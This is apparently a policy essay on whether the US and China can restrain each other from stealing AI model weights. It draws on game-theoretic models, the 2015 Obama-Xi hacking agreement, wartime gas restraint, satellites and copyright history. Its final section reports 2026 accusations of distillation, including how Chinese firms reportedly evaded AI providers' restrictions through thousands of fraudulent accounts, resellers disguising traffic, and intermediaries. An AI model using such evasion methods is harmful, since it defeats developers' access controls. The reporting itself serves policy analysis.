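A more sceptical 1988 article, *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, argues that unequal dependence does not give a government political influence. The less dependent side can use its position to get better economic terms, such as lower prices. To get a political concession as well, it has to make the whole exchange more attractive to both sides than a purely economic bargain, which in effect means accepting worse terms than it could otherwise have had. A footnote adds that a large country that already sets its tariffs at the level most profitable to itself has no trade influence left to use for politics.

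On this view, America should ask whether Chinese restraint is worth paying for. Suppose America loses 30 a period to Chinese theft and gains 1 from its own. Without an understanding, China gets 10 − 2 = 8 and America gets 1 − 30 = −29. If both hold back and America pays China 10 a period for as long as China does so, China gets 10 and America gets −10, so both are better off. The payment also makes restraint self-enforcing, because China would lose it by stealing and 10 is more than the 9.1 that the condition requires.

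America could offer China access to a market or a product instead of cash, if China valued it enough. Without Chinese secrets to protect, the two countries can't simply exchange promises not to steal, but America could still compensate China for holding back, provided that theft hurts America more than it helps China. One objection is that compensating one country for not stealing invites others to ask for the same, and gives China a reason to build up its ability to steal before the next negotiation. Congress might object too.

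### Posting something to lose

A party with nothing to lose can sometimes create something to lose. Raub repeats Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to release her prisoner but is afraid that he will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has never done such a thing, do one in front of her. She can then trust him to stay quiet, because she could reveal his secret if he didn't.

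China could do something similar by depositing money in a neutral country and agreeing to forfeit it after a proven theft. With L = 2, China would gain a net 82 by cheating. If the forfeit came one period after the theft, the deposit would have to be at least 82/0.9, or about 91, to offset that gain. Forfeiting it would be equivalent to a penalty of 9.1 a period forever.

A deposit makes a promise more believable, but not more attractive to the side making it. In Raub's example, an employee buys a house near his new job to show that he means to stay, because he wants the employer to invest in him. China has no comparable reason to post a deposit if the understanding leaves it worse off. Combining a payment from America with a deposit from China could solve this. If America paid slightly more than 8 a period, China would prefer the understanding to mutual theft. It would then gain nothing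 in later periods by cheating, so a deposit of about 11, instead of 91, would be enough to outweigh the 10 that it could take today.

In Raub's fuller model, nobody posts hostages of unlimited size because things can go wrong even when both sides are honest. In this case, a criminal gang might steal the weights and China might get the blame. The more likely such accidents are, the less China would be willing to deposit. Raub's analysis also implies that when accidents are frequent, it matters more that a lost hostage compensates the victim. But if the forfeited money went to America, America would have a reason to make accusations.

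Posting a hostage can also reveal intentions, as long as doing so is easier for an honest party than a dishonest one. A sum of money would reveal little about China, which could afford it whether or not it was honest. Letting foreign investigators trace suspected intrusions to their source might reveal more, because a government running a theft programme would have more to hide from them. But any government that agreed to this would also have to expose other intelligence work, which is probably reason enough to refuse.

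### What the model leaves out

The condition g ≤ dL assumes that America notices every theft by the next period. With L = 12, restraint holds only if that assumption is true. If America took two periods to respond, the right side would be d²L, or 9.7, less than the gain of 10. If it noticed only half of all thefts, a single theft would bring a gain of 10 today and an expected loss of 9 later. Delayed responses and missed thefts are both realistic, because copying is hard to detect, and they weaken the fear of retaliation even between two countries with valuable secrets.

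The model also has no final period. If both governments knew when their rivalry would end, neither would fear retaliation for theft in the last period, so both would steal then. Knowing this, they would have no reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the present. Keohane notes that this argument relies on perfect information. Even a little uncertainty about the other player can make reciprocity rational again. The argument would matter most if Beijing or Washington came to believe that a single AI model would decide the competition.

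The two countries are also not single decision-makers. *Anarchy, Egoism, and Third Images* (Gowa 1986) argues that Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the best-known application of repeated games to international politics, understates how much conflict depends on what happens inside each state. A Chinese company that lost its weights would bear most of L, while an intelligence service that stole American ones might get the credit for g. For restraint to hold, Beijing would have to care about the company's loss and be able to restrain the service, and possibly other companies. In America, the developers would suffer most from Chinese theft, but the government would decide whether to retaliate, and exporters would pay for many of the linked penalties.

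Finally, g and L are fixed in the model, although both governments can change them. Better security at American companies makes theft harder and so lowers g. But with L = 2, g would have to fall from 10 to 1.8 before China's own exposure was enough to deter it from stealing. China could raise L by keeping more of its models secret.

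## Was fear of retaliation in kind behind the 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking?

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack companies to give its own companies an advantage. Intrusions from China had been falling for more than a year by then, and they seem to have stayed low for a while afterwards. If China held back because it feared American theft in return, the agreement would be a precedent for the two countries leaving each other's model weights alone. In public, however, Washington threatened China with prosecutions and sanctions, and never threatened to steal Chinese secrets in return.

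### From the first indictment to the promise

American officials had complained about Chinese hacking for years, but the public took little notice until February 2013, when a report known as APT1 traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security company behind APT1, argues that the publicity probably helped Washington confront Beijing. Obama was preparing to raise Chinese hacking with Xi at a summit in June 2013 when Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to America's own hacking.

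On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had charged employees of a foreign government with commercial hacking. The officers were in China, where the US could not arrest them, so the charges did them little direct harm. But the case showed that American investigators could trace intrusions to named people. Three months later, prosecutors charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of data on Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft and two Lockheed fighters.

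Washington then threatened financial sanctions. An executive order of 1 April 2015 let the government freeze the property of people and organizations involved in serious hacking, and Obama said it would apply to those who stole trade secrets for profit. By August, the government was reportedly preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from stolen secrets, according to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021). These companies were better targets than the hackers because a Chinese exporter may have American customers and bank accounts, which an army officer probably lacks.

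On 16 September, Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Shortly before Xi arrived, Obama also told American business leaders that he was preparing measures that would seriously strain relations if China did not resolve the problem.

The two presidents announced their agreement on 25 September. Obama said that officials had made progress before the visit and finished the work during it (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). But he warned that hackers who persisted could still face sanctions (Spetalnick and Martina, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, 2015). He added at the news conference that he could punish past as well as future hacking.

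Xi said he wanted Washington to recognize China as a market economy and loosen controls on exports of civilian technology. Obama's list of what they had agreed on included neither. In return for the promise on hacking, China seems mainly to have got a state visit without new sanctions.

### What the promise left permitted

Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The condition about intent excludes most espionage from the promise. A spy who copied an engine design for the air force would not break it, even if a manufacturer later found the design useful. Burke says that both leaders tacitly accepted hacking for national security, but neither explained how it differed from commercial hacking.

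The promise also covered only theft by computer, so a government could still pay an employee to carry documents out of a building. Private hacking broke the promise only if a government knowingly supported it. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, and Obama replied that he could not vouch for every American either.

These gaps would matter a great deal for AI. If a Chinese agency broke into an American developer's servers and copied a model for military use, it could claim to have kept the 2015 promise, even though a Chinese company could run the same files the next day.

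Under the agreement, both governments promised to answer requests for help with hacking cases and to cooperate in investigating them, according to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. The agreement included no inspections or penalties. Its terms would help against a criminal gang that neither government wanted to protect, but could do little about a theft that one of them had ordered.

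Burke nevertheless considers the agreement a breakthrough, because no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between hacking for commerce and hacking for national security. Two months later, at a summit in Antalya, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies adopted almost the same wording. Burke doubts that they would have done so without the US-China agreement. The G20 statement extended the promise to many more governments but added no new means of enforcing it.

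### Did America give anything up?

By its own account, the United States had already barred its agencies from the kind of commercial hacking it renounced in the 2015 agreement. In January 2014, Obama issued the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), also called Presidential Policy Directive 28. Signals intelligence means spying on communications and computer systems. The directive allows American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to give American companies a competitive advantage.

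If the agencies obeyed this rule, America gave up nothing with its 2015 promise, and China gained no new protection. In the repeated game, China's loss from American commercial theft would have been zero with or without an agreement, so fear of that loss could not have deterred China from stealing.

Chinese officials denied that China was the thief and the United States the victim. When the APT1 report appeared, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Hong Lei, called its accusations unfounded, irresponsible and unprofessional. On the day of the indictment, the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, wrote that Snowden's leaks had revealed American "hypocrisy and arrogance".

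China's strongest example was the National Security Agency's intrusion into Huawei, which had become public only two months earlier. Huawei was a private company that competed with American ones, so to Huawei the operation would have looked much like the thefts described in the indictment. Washington responded to such comparisons by saying that it spied for national security and not to help American companies.

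The directive allows many operations of this kind. A footnote lists economic purposes that do not count as seeking a competitive advantage, such as finding violations of trade rules or sanctions, or detecting government influence. An American agency could therefore read a Chinese company's internal messages to learn whether it was evading sanctions or taking orders from Beijing. The directive also covers only signals intelligence, so it does not restrict the use of human spies.

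The distinction suited the United States, which was proposing to ban the kind of theft it needed least. Its government wanted to know what Chinese companies and officials were planning, but its companies led in many of the industries concerned and had less to gain from foreign designs than China, which was trying to catch up.

China is unlikely to have made its promise mainly to protect its companies from American spies. The agreement would not have protected Huawei from another intrusion, since Washington considered such operations legitimate. If Beijing thought that Washington was lying when it denied passing Chinese secrets to American companies, the American promise would have been valuable only if Beijing also believed that a government that ignored its own rule would obey a new agreement with the same content.

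### How FireEye counted the intrusions

The best public evidence on whether China kept its promise comes from FireEye's 2016 study. The company combined its investigations of hacked organizations with data from the networks it monitored and the security products it sold. It followed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and counted a case whenever one of them broke into a victim's network. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 cases, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries and territories.

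Chinese intrusions fell steeply, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The article also reports that FireEye had tracked some 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but that only 13 broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

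FireEye's chart presumably counts every intrusion still active in a given month, including those that began much earlier. If it counted only new intrusions, 70 a month would have exceeded FireEye's total of 262 in less than four months. A fall in the monthly figures could therefore mean that victims were expelling old intruders, that fewer new ones were getting in, or both.

The data for the last months is also the least reliable, because victims often discover intrusions long after they begin. FireEye published its study in June 2016, so it had probably not yet heard of some intrusions that started that spring. This delay could not have caused the fall in 2014, two years before publication, but it could make the period after the agreement look quieter than it was.

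Even a perfect count of intrusions would not measure compliance, because some served purposes that the promise allowed. FireEye says it often could not tell which ones did. Navigation technology, for example, has both military and commercial uses. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group collected files on navigation software inside an American technology company, probably to take them. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, but FireEye saw no theft of data there.

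FireEye's director of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that intrusions continued but that her company no longer saw data theft on the earlier scale. She added that it was hard to know whether the intruders worked for a state or what their motives were. The evidence supports a large fall in detected hacking but only weakly supports the claim that China stopped stealing for commercial gain.

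### Sanctions, reorganization or better hiding?

The decline began in the middle of 2014, so neither the agreement nor the sanctions order of April 2015 can have started it. The indictment of May 2014 fits the timing much better, although that doesn't prove it was the cause. FireEye also noticed a further drop before Xi's visit, possibly arranged to avoid embarrassment during the meeting. The threat of sanctions could explain that drop, and it probably helps explain why Xi made the promise.

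Changes inside China may have mattered at least as much. In February 2014, Xi took charge of a new body for internet security, and he was already punishing officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes. FireEye thinks central control left fewer opportunities for unauthorized hacking. At the end of 2015, the PLA moved its hacking operations into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. Mike Oppenheim of FireEye suggested to FCW that the reorganization had contributed to an "administrative lull". The general fall across the 26 countries and territories fits this explanation well, since fear of American sanctions should have protected American companies most. FireEye did not publish monthly figures for each country, which would have allowed a better test.

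However, some hackers changed targets instead of slowing down. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab told Reuters that groups using Chinese-language tools had been unusually active against Russian targets since late 2015, and that others had attacked India, Japan and South Korea. One of them, known as Mirage or APT 15, appeared to have stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to Russian government and diplomatic targets. FireEye describes another group that seems to have stopped breaking into American organizations after 2014. It then attacked organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using hacked American servers.

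A unit in administrative confusion would presumably be less active against all its targets. A shift away from American targets looks more like a decision, and fear of American penalties is an obvious reason for it. Another is a change in intelligence priorities, because China had disputes with several neighbours at the time.

Fortune suggested that Chinese hackers might simply have become better at avoiding detection. One group that FireEye tracked did replace many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, and some of the new ones were harder to detect. But another group attacked chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools or servers, and FireEye found no coordinated change of methods. Better concealment also doesn't explain why some groups disappeared from American networks but remained visible in other countries. It remains a serious possibility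 for groups that FireEye had never identified, because a count based on 72 suspected groups would miss them.

The agreement most plausibly came from both American pressure and Xi's own reasons for controlling his hackers. Burke mentions the argument that China endorsed the promise because it helped an existing campaign against military corruption. If so, Xi gave up less than it seemed, and the threat of a moderate penalty could have been enough to persuade him. A threat of the same size might not protect the weights of a leading AI model, because Beijing would have no comparable domestic reason to leave them alone.

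### How long did it last?

In March 2018, two and a half years after the agreement, the US Trade Representative published findings accusing China of continuing to hack American companies for their trade secrets. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* quotes an expert who thought this was the first explicit charge. Earlier accusations were only that China had exploited the agreement's "gray area", which experts said included attacks on private defence contractors.

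The findings described a policy that had continued for more than a decade. Taken literally, this means that China never stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the optimism of 2016. But the Trade Representative was building a case for tariffs and had a reason to make the accusation as broad as possible. According to FreightWaves' *USTR*, the same office reported in November 2018 that Chinese hacking had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March.

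Indictments give more detail, although they too are only accusations. In November 2017, the Justice Department charged three men from a security company in Guangzhou. It alleged that one of them had stolen files on satellite navigation from the American company Trimble in January 2016, less than four months after Xi's promise. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering this, so the theft would not necessarily have broken the agreement.

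A year later, the department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who it said had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Their group had allegedly broken into companies that manage other businesses' computer systems and used that access to reach the customers. The indictment dates this campaign from about 2014, so it would have continued throughout the period of supposed restraint. Because the defendants in 2014 had been army officers, the new charges suggest that some of the hacking had moved from the PLA to the ministry, where hackers used methods that victims found harder to notice.

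Burke offers several reasons why the agreement might have weakened. Xi may have regarded it as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Donald Trump took office. The Trump administration also began to treat economic security as part of national security, which made it easier for China to justify commercial spying on the same grounds. Another likely reason is that China could no longer expect to escape the tariffs merely by hacking less, because the Trade Representative's complaints also covered Chinese subsidies and industrial policy.

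In 2018 the US government accused China of breaking the agreement, but it did not publicly respond by allowing its own agencies to steal for American companies. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) repeated the ban on doing so. A secret exception is possible, but no public evidence suggests that the United States threatened retaliation in kind before the agreement or carried it out afterwards.

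The case therefore tests linked penalties. The threat of sanctions helped obtain a promise and may have diverted some hackers from American companies for at most about two and a half years. A reprieve of that length would be short for an aircraft engine maker, whose designs stay valuable for decades, but worth more to an AI developer, since the best free models caught up with GPT-5 in about eight months.

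## Has restraint survived in other fields where only one side was exposed?

The United States never threatened to retaliate in kind over commercial hacking, so that dispute does not show whether such a threat would have worked. Armies did threaten to retaliate in kind against poison gas in the 1930s and 1940s, and one of them fought both an enemy that could respond with gas and one that could not. Satellites and copyright are looser comparisons, but in both cases the less exposed side later had more to lose, so we can ask whether its behaviour changed as a result.

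### One army, two kinds of enemy

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war. Italy ratified it in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in September 1935, two weeks before Italy invaded. That December, after an Ethiopian offensive cut some Italian supply lines, Italian aircraft began dropping gas. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) describes how the aircraft first dropped bombs filled with sulphur mustard, which burns the skin and lungs, and later sprayed it from the air. Many Ethiopian soldiers wore sandals or went barefoot, leaving their feet exposed. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, but Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers.

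Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas, so it asked other countries to punish Italy. The League of Nations had already imposed limited economic sanctions over the invasion that excluded oil. Italy faced those sanctions whether or not it used gas, so they gave it no reason to refrain. Britain and France could have done more, but they saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. In June 1936 the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, complained that the League had even let Italy send troops through the Suez Canal.

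Japan used gas in China on a larger scale. Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* summarizes a 1991 Chinese army history that lists 2,091 attacks and about 80,000 casualties between 1937 and 1945. A 1946 Chinese count had 1,312 attacks and about 37,000 casualties, but it mostly left out attacks on Communist guerrillas. The 1991 history appeared while China was pressing Japan to remove abandoned gas shells, which gave its publishers a reason to favor high figures. Even so, a leading Japanese historian of the subject called it highly reliable. Chinese troops had no gas to retaliate with and few proper masks, so some made do with powdered charcoal wrapped in cloth.

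When Japan attacked the United States and the British Empire in December 1941, its army ordered commanders not to use gas against them, though it was allowing gas in China at the time. The best account of why is the *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, GHQ AFPAC, 1946), which American officers in occupied Japan wrote after questioning Japanese leaders. Most of those leaders said that the emperor would have had to decide personally on gas attacks against the Western powers, because those powers could retaliate against Japan itself. The chief of the army's general staff had authorized gas in China, probably without asking the emperor.

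Tojo Hideki, prime minister for most of the war, told the Americans that he had overruled the general staff when it wanted to use gas as American forces closed in. He gave three reasons: Japan's treaty obligations, America's greater capacity to make gas, and the exposure of Japan's crowded cities to air attack. The treaties cannot explain why Japan treated its enemies differently, because China had joined the Geneva Protocol and the United States had not ratified it. The American investigators warned that their witnesses feared trial as war criminals, so Tojo had a motive to mention the law.

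His other two reasons fit what Japan did. In the summer of 1944 the army withdrew gas munitions from its front-line troops, in case a desperate unit used them and provoked massive retaliation. It was even prepared to overlook small gas attacks by the Allies.

### Could an ally supply the missing threat?

China could not itself threaten Japan with retaliation for gas attacks, so in 1942 its foreign minister asked Washington to do so on China's behalf, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Welles)*. Roosevelt (1942) made the threat in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, saying that if Japan continued, the United States would treat gas attacks on China as attacks on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full measure".

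Roosevelt's warning did not end the gas attacks. Tojo and Field Marshal Hata, who had commanded Japanese forces in central China, told the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer that the policy of using tear and sneezing gas in China lasted until at least late 1944. They denied using anything deadlier, but a captured Japanese document describes Chinese soldiers suffocating from these gases. The warning may have discouraged the use of mustard gas, but that is hard to tell from the surviving evidence.

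Japan had some reason to doubt that America would start a gas war for China's sake. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, reports that the British army preferred to ignore Japan's gas attacks in China because retaliating might have brought gas warfare to India. A threat made on another country's behalf is weaker if carrying it out would expose the country making it, or its allies, to retaliation.

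### Why Germany and the Western Allies held back

Germany murdered civilians with gas in its camps, but neither it nor the Western Allies used gas against the other on the battlefield. The simplest explanation is that each feared the other would retaliate. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, takes this view. The Allies would have used gas only in response to an enemy attack, and the Axis countries presumably held back because they knew the Allies had gas too.

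Legro puts more weight on what each country's armed forces believed about fighting, which made neither eager to use gas. British officers disliked it because it had involved civilian chemists in military matters during the First World War, and the air force did not want to give up room in its bombers for it. German generals planned to win by moving fast, and gas would have burdened their supply lines with shells and produced casualties who needed a great deal of care.

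As evidence, Legro examines accidents and isolated attacks that could have started a gas war. In 1939 Polish defenders killed several German soldiers with mustard gas at the Jaslo bridge. The German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and did not retaliate with gas. In December 1943, at Bari in Italy, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The gas spread over the harbour and town, and about 1,000 civilians died along with soldiers. The Allies hid the cause for as long as they could. By contrast, when German aircraft bombed London by accident in August 1940, Britain, whose air force had wanted to bomb German cities all along, responded by bombing Berlin.

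An army that feared a gas war would have behaved much like one that merely disliked gas. After Jaslo, the German Foreign Ministry wanted to use the attack for propaganda, but General Halder stopped the ministry, apparently because he feared starting a gas war. Better evidence for Legro's view comes from 1944, when British commanders still refused to accept that Japan had used gas, even though India was no longer in danger. But beliefs shared by a whole army cannot easily explain why the Japanese army gassed Chinese soldiers and spared American ones.

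Legro also acknowledges other causes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000). He writes that many of Germany's newest gases were not ready for use, that the country was short of raw materials, and that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least its armed forces.

*Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, gives a third explanation. Fear of retaliation did not stop Germany and Britain from bombing each other's cities, so Price and Tannenwald ask why it would have stopped them from using gas. They attribute the restraint to a norm, a shared belief that decent countries do not use gas. The norm began partly by chance. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned gas shells before anyone had developed one, largely because they thought the ban hardly mattered. Later negotiators could then present new bans as confirmations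 of an old rule. Armies that expected never to use gas also prepared less to use it.

The strongest evidence for the norm is that the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in tunnels and caves in the Pacific, where it would have been very effective. Japan would have tried to answer a large gas attack, so Price and Tannenwald go slightly too far when they say it posed no threat of retaliation. But its stocks were small and it could not have done much harm to American cities, so fear of retaliation alone does not explain American restraint.

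The norm against gas had limits, however. The 1899 declaration bound its signatories only in wars with each other, and Price and Tannenwald argue that Europeans came to see gas as unacceptable between "civilized" countries but less so elsewhere. Italy publicly claimed that Ethiopia was not "civilized." The norm was therefore weakest where the victim could not retaliate, which makes it hard to tell whether Italy used gas because Ethiopia was seen as uncivilized or because Ethiopia had no gas of its own.

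Italy had plenty of soldiers and cities to lose, but Ethiopia could not reach them, so gas of its own or a determined ally would have made it safer. America's problem with AI is different. Better spies would not help it in the same way, because China's published weights are not worth stealing. Publishing a model also removes the reason to steal it, whereas no country could have protected its population from gas by giving something away.

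### Satellites and computer networks

China could still become more exposed as it develops. Gompert and Saunders, of the US National Defense University, predicted this for satellites and computer networks in *Sino-American Strategic Restraint in an Age of Vulnerability* (January 2012). They believed that attackers had a lasting advantage in both fields. Satellites are fragile, easy to track and much more expensive than the missiles that destroy them. Defending a large network is slower and more expensive than attacking it. If neither country can protect itself, each has to rely on the other's restraint.

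At the time, America had far more to lose. In their 2011 book on the same subject, *The Paradox of Power*, Gompert and Saunders estimated that America had invested about $60 billion in satellites and China about $10 billion. America operated four satellites for every Chinese one, but its economy was also nearly four times as large. Relative to economic output, China was catching up, with one working satellite for every $100 billion, compared with one for every $70 billion in America. Gompert and Saunders argued that the Chinese government would have more to fear from an exchange of attacks as the country's companies and armed forces came to depend on satellites and networks.

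One proposal was for the United States and China to promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons, interfere with the other's satellites or attack its critical networks. Fear of retaliation would support each promise, and regular talks would reduce misunderstandings.

Gompert and Saunders did not expect China to agree at once. The Chinese armed forces might see attacks on American satellites and networks as their best chance of avoiding defeat in a war. China might accept the nuclear promise, which matched its existing policy, and refuse the other two. They therefore advised Washington to offer the nuclear promise only together with the others, maintain its own means of attack, and make clear that it would retaliate. In effect, they proposed using the nuclear promise, a reward from another field, to make up for China's low exposure until that exposure grew.

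The nuclear promise may have been too small a reward for China. Gompert and Saunders themselves wrote that America would give up little of substance by making it, since China would soon be able to retaliate after any nuclear attack. By the same reasoning, the promise would have given China little extra safety. American presidents have kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, so the exchange has never been tested.

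China's dependence did grow, and by 2025 it had more than a thousand satellites, including its own navigation system. But the two governments have not publicly exchanged the promises that Gompert and Saunders proposed. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of missiles against satellites, and China voted against a United Nations resolution calling on other countries to do the same. In February 2024 American security agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China has denied such accusations. If the agencies are right, China has kept preparing for this kind of attack even as its own dependence has grown.

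Neither the United States nor China is known to have destroyed the other's satellites or shut down its critical networks. This was already true when China depended much less on its own satellites and networks, so its growing dependence cannot explain the restraint. A more obvious reason is that the two countries are at peace and such an attack could start a war.

AI also differs from satellites in how exposure grows. A country that uses satellites more has more to lose if someone attacks them, but Chinese companies could run much of their business on open-weight models without acquiring any secrets that America could steal. They would suffer if someone disrupted their data centres, but that would be sabotage rather than theft. The promise on networks that Gompert and Saunders wanted would not have protected model weights, because it expressly left countries free to collect intelligence.

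### When America was the copier

In nineteenth-century publishing, the United States was in the position that China occupies in AI. Its first federal copyright law, in 1790, protected only citizens and residents, and expressly allowed Americans to reprint foreign books. American publishers could therefore sell Charles Dickens's novels without paying him. When he complained about this on a tour of the country in 1842, some American newspapers attacked him. Congress first protected foreign authors in the International Copyright Act of 1891.

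America may have changed its law because its own authors now had something to lose abroad. The Act supports this, since it protected foreigners only if their country gave Americans copyright on much the same terms as its own citizens. Some American authors did care about foreign sales. Mark Twain stayed in Montreal in 1881 partly to be on British territory when *The Prince and the Pauper* came out.

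But American authors had been losing money abroad for decades before Congress extended copyright to foreign authors in 1891. In 1852, British publishers sold *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in enormous numbers, mostly without paying Harriet Beecher Stowe. The 39-year delay that followed suggests that exposure alone was not enough to make Congress act.

American authors had a second grievance, which did not depend on foreigners copying their work. Because Congress denied copyright to foreigners, an American publisher had to pay an American novelist but could print a British novel without paying its author. This put American authors at a disadvantage in their own market. They organized to change the law in the 1880s, and for many of them higher prices for British books would be as useful as income from Britain.

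Publishers changed their minds because their own system of restraint, which relied on the threat of retaliation, had collapsed. No American company owned the rights to a foreign book, but the large ones followed an unwritten rule called the courtesy of the trade. The first to announce a foreign book could publish it without competition, and it often paid the author something. A company that broke the rule could expect others to reprint its own foreign titles. In the 1870s new publishers such as George Munro began selling the same novels for ten or twenty cents. They had no established list of foreign authors whose books competitors could reprint in return, so the threat did not deter them. Harper & Brothers, one of the largest companies, responded with its own cheap series, but a price war could not restore the rule. Several established publishers came to prefer a copyright law.

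Printers still feared losing work to Britain, so the Act won their unions' support by protecting foreign books only if the type was set in the United States. Reciprocity shaped the law, but passing it required a coalition of American interests. Munro's competitors could also turn to Congress and the courts after retaliation failed, whereas American AI developers have no court that could restrain Beijing.

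A novelist can still lose sales if people copy a book after it is published, but a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its model weights has already given up most of the income it could have made from selling them.

A similar domestic grievance could arise in China. If the government stole an American model and gave it to one Chinese developer, the others would face a competitor that had not paid to train its model. They might object to the theft, as American authors objected to free British novels. But a developer that expected to receive the stolen weights would want more thefts, and companies in China have less influence over intelligence agencies than American authors had over Congress.

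### What made the less exposed side hold back?

China has less to lose from the theft of weights, so it most resembles the less exposed side in each of these cases.

| Less exposed side | Other side | What it did | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ethiopia | Used gas | No retaliation in kind and weak sanctions |
| Japan | China | Used gas | No Chinese retaliation and a doubtful American threat |
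| United States | Japan | Did not use gas | Mainly a norm |
| China | United States, in space | No known attack on satellites | Fear of a wider war |
| United States | Britain, in copyright | Copied for a century, then stopped | Interests at home, with a demand for reciprocity |

Fear of retaliation best explains why Japan, the more exposed side, spared American soldiers, but it does not explain why the United States spared Japanese ones. This is the only one of the five cases in which the less exposed side gave up a useful weapon during a war mainly because of a norm.

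A similar norm would be hard to establish for model weights. Even countries that used gas felt they had to excuse or deny it. Italy called its gas attacks a reprisal for Ethiopian war crimes and did not officially admit them until 1996. Few people feel the same revulsion at copying files, and the norm in the 2015 agreement covered only commercial theft.

Penalties have a mixed record in other fields. The risk of war probably protects satellites, but a threat to go to war over copied files would be hard to believe. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia, the countries best able to punish it wanted its help against Germany more than they wanted to stop the attacks. A trade penalty for stealing model weights could fail for the same reason if Washington needed Beijing's cooperation on something it considered more urgent.

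## Can chips, trade and sanctions replace the threat of theft?

Nobody has publicly shown that China stole the weights of a leading American model, so there is no record of how Washington would punish such a theft. The nearest case is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. For most of 2026, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and the two governments argued about whether this was theft.

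### A year of accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Resellers supplied the accounts, and one of them ran more than 20,000 at a time, mixing the developers' requests with unrelated ones to hide them. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, while Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted examples of a model using tools.

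OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written software to collect answers from OpenAI's models and used intermediaries to get around its restrictions. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

On 23 April the White House accused organizations "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a memo, it promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. A day later the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with governments around the world, and also complained formally to Beijing. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) compared these steps to those that had failed to stop twenty years of Chinese technology theft. He noted that the memo left out chip controls, which he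 considers America's most effective tool. A quarrel over chips could have upset Trump's upcoming trip to Beijing, where Axios expected him to push for economic concessions (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the complaint with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, warning that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment. Reuters reported the exchange in November, in an article that NDTV carried.

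The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* goes through it company by company. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said which American models each had used. They described distillation as the core of how these companies build their models. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, but did not say it had ordered it.

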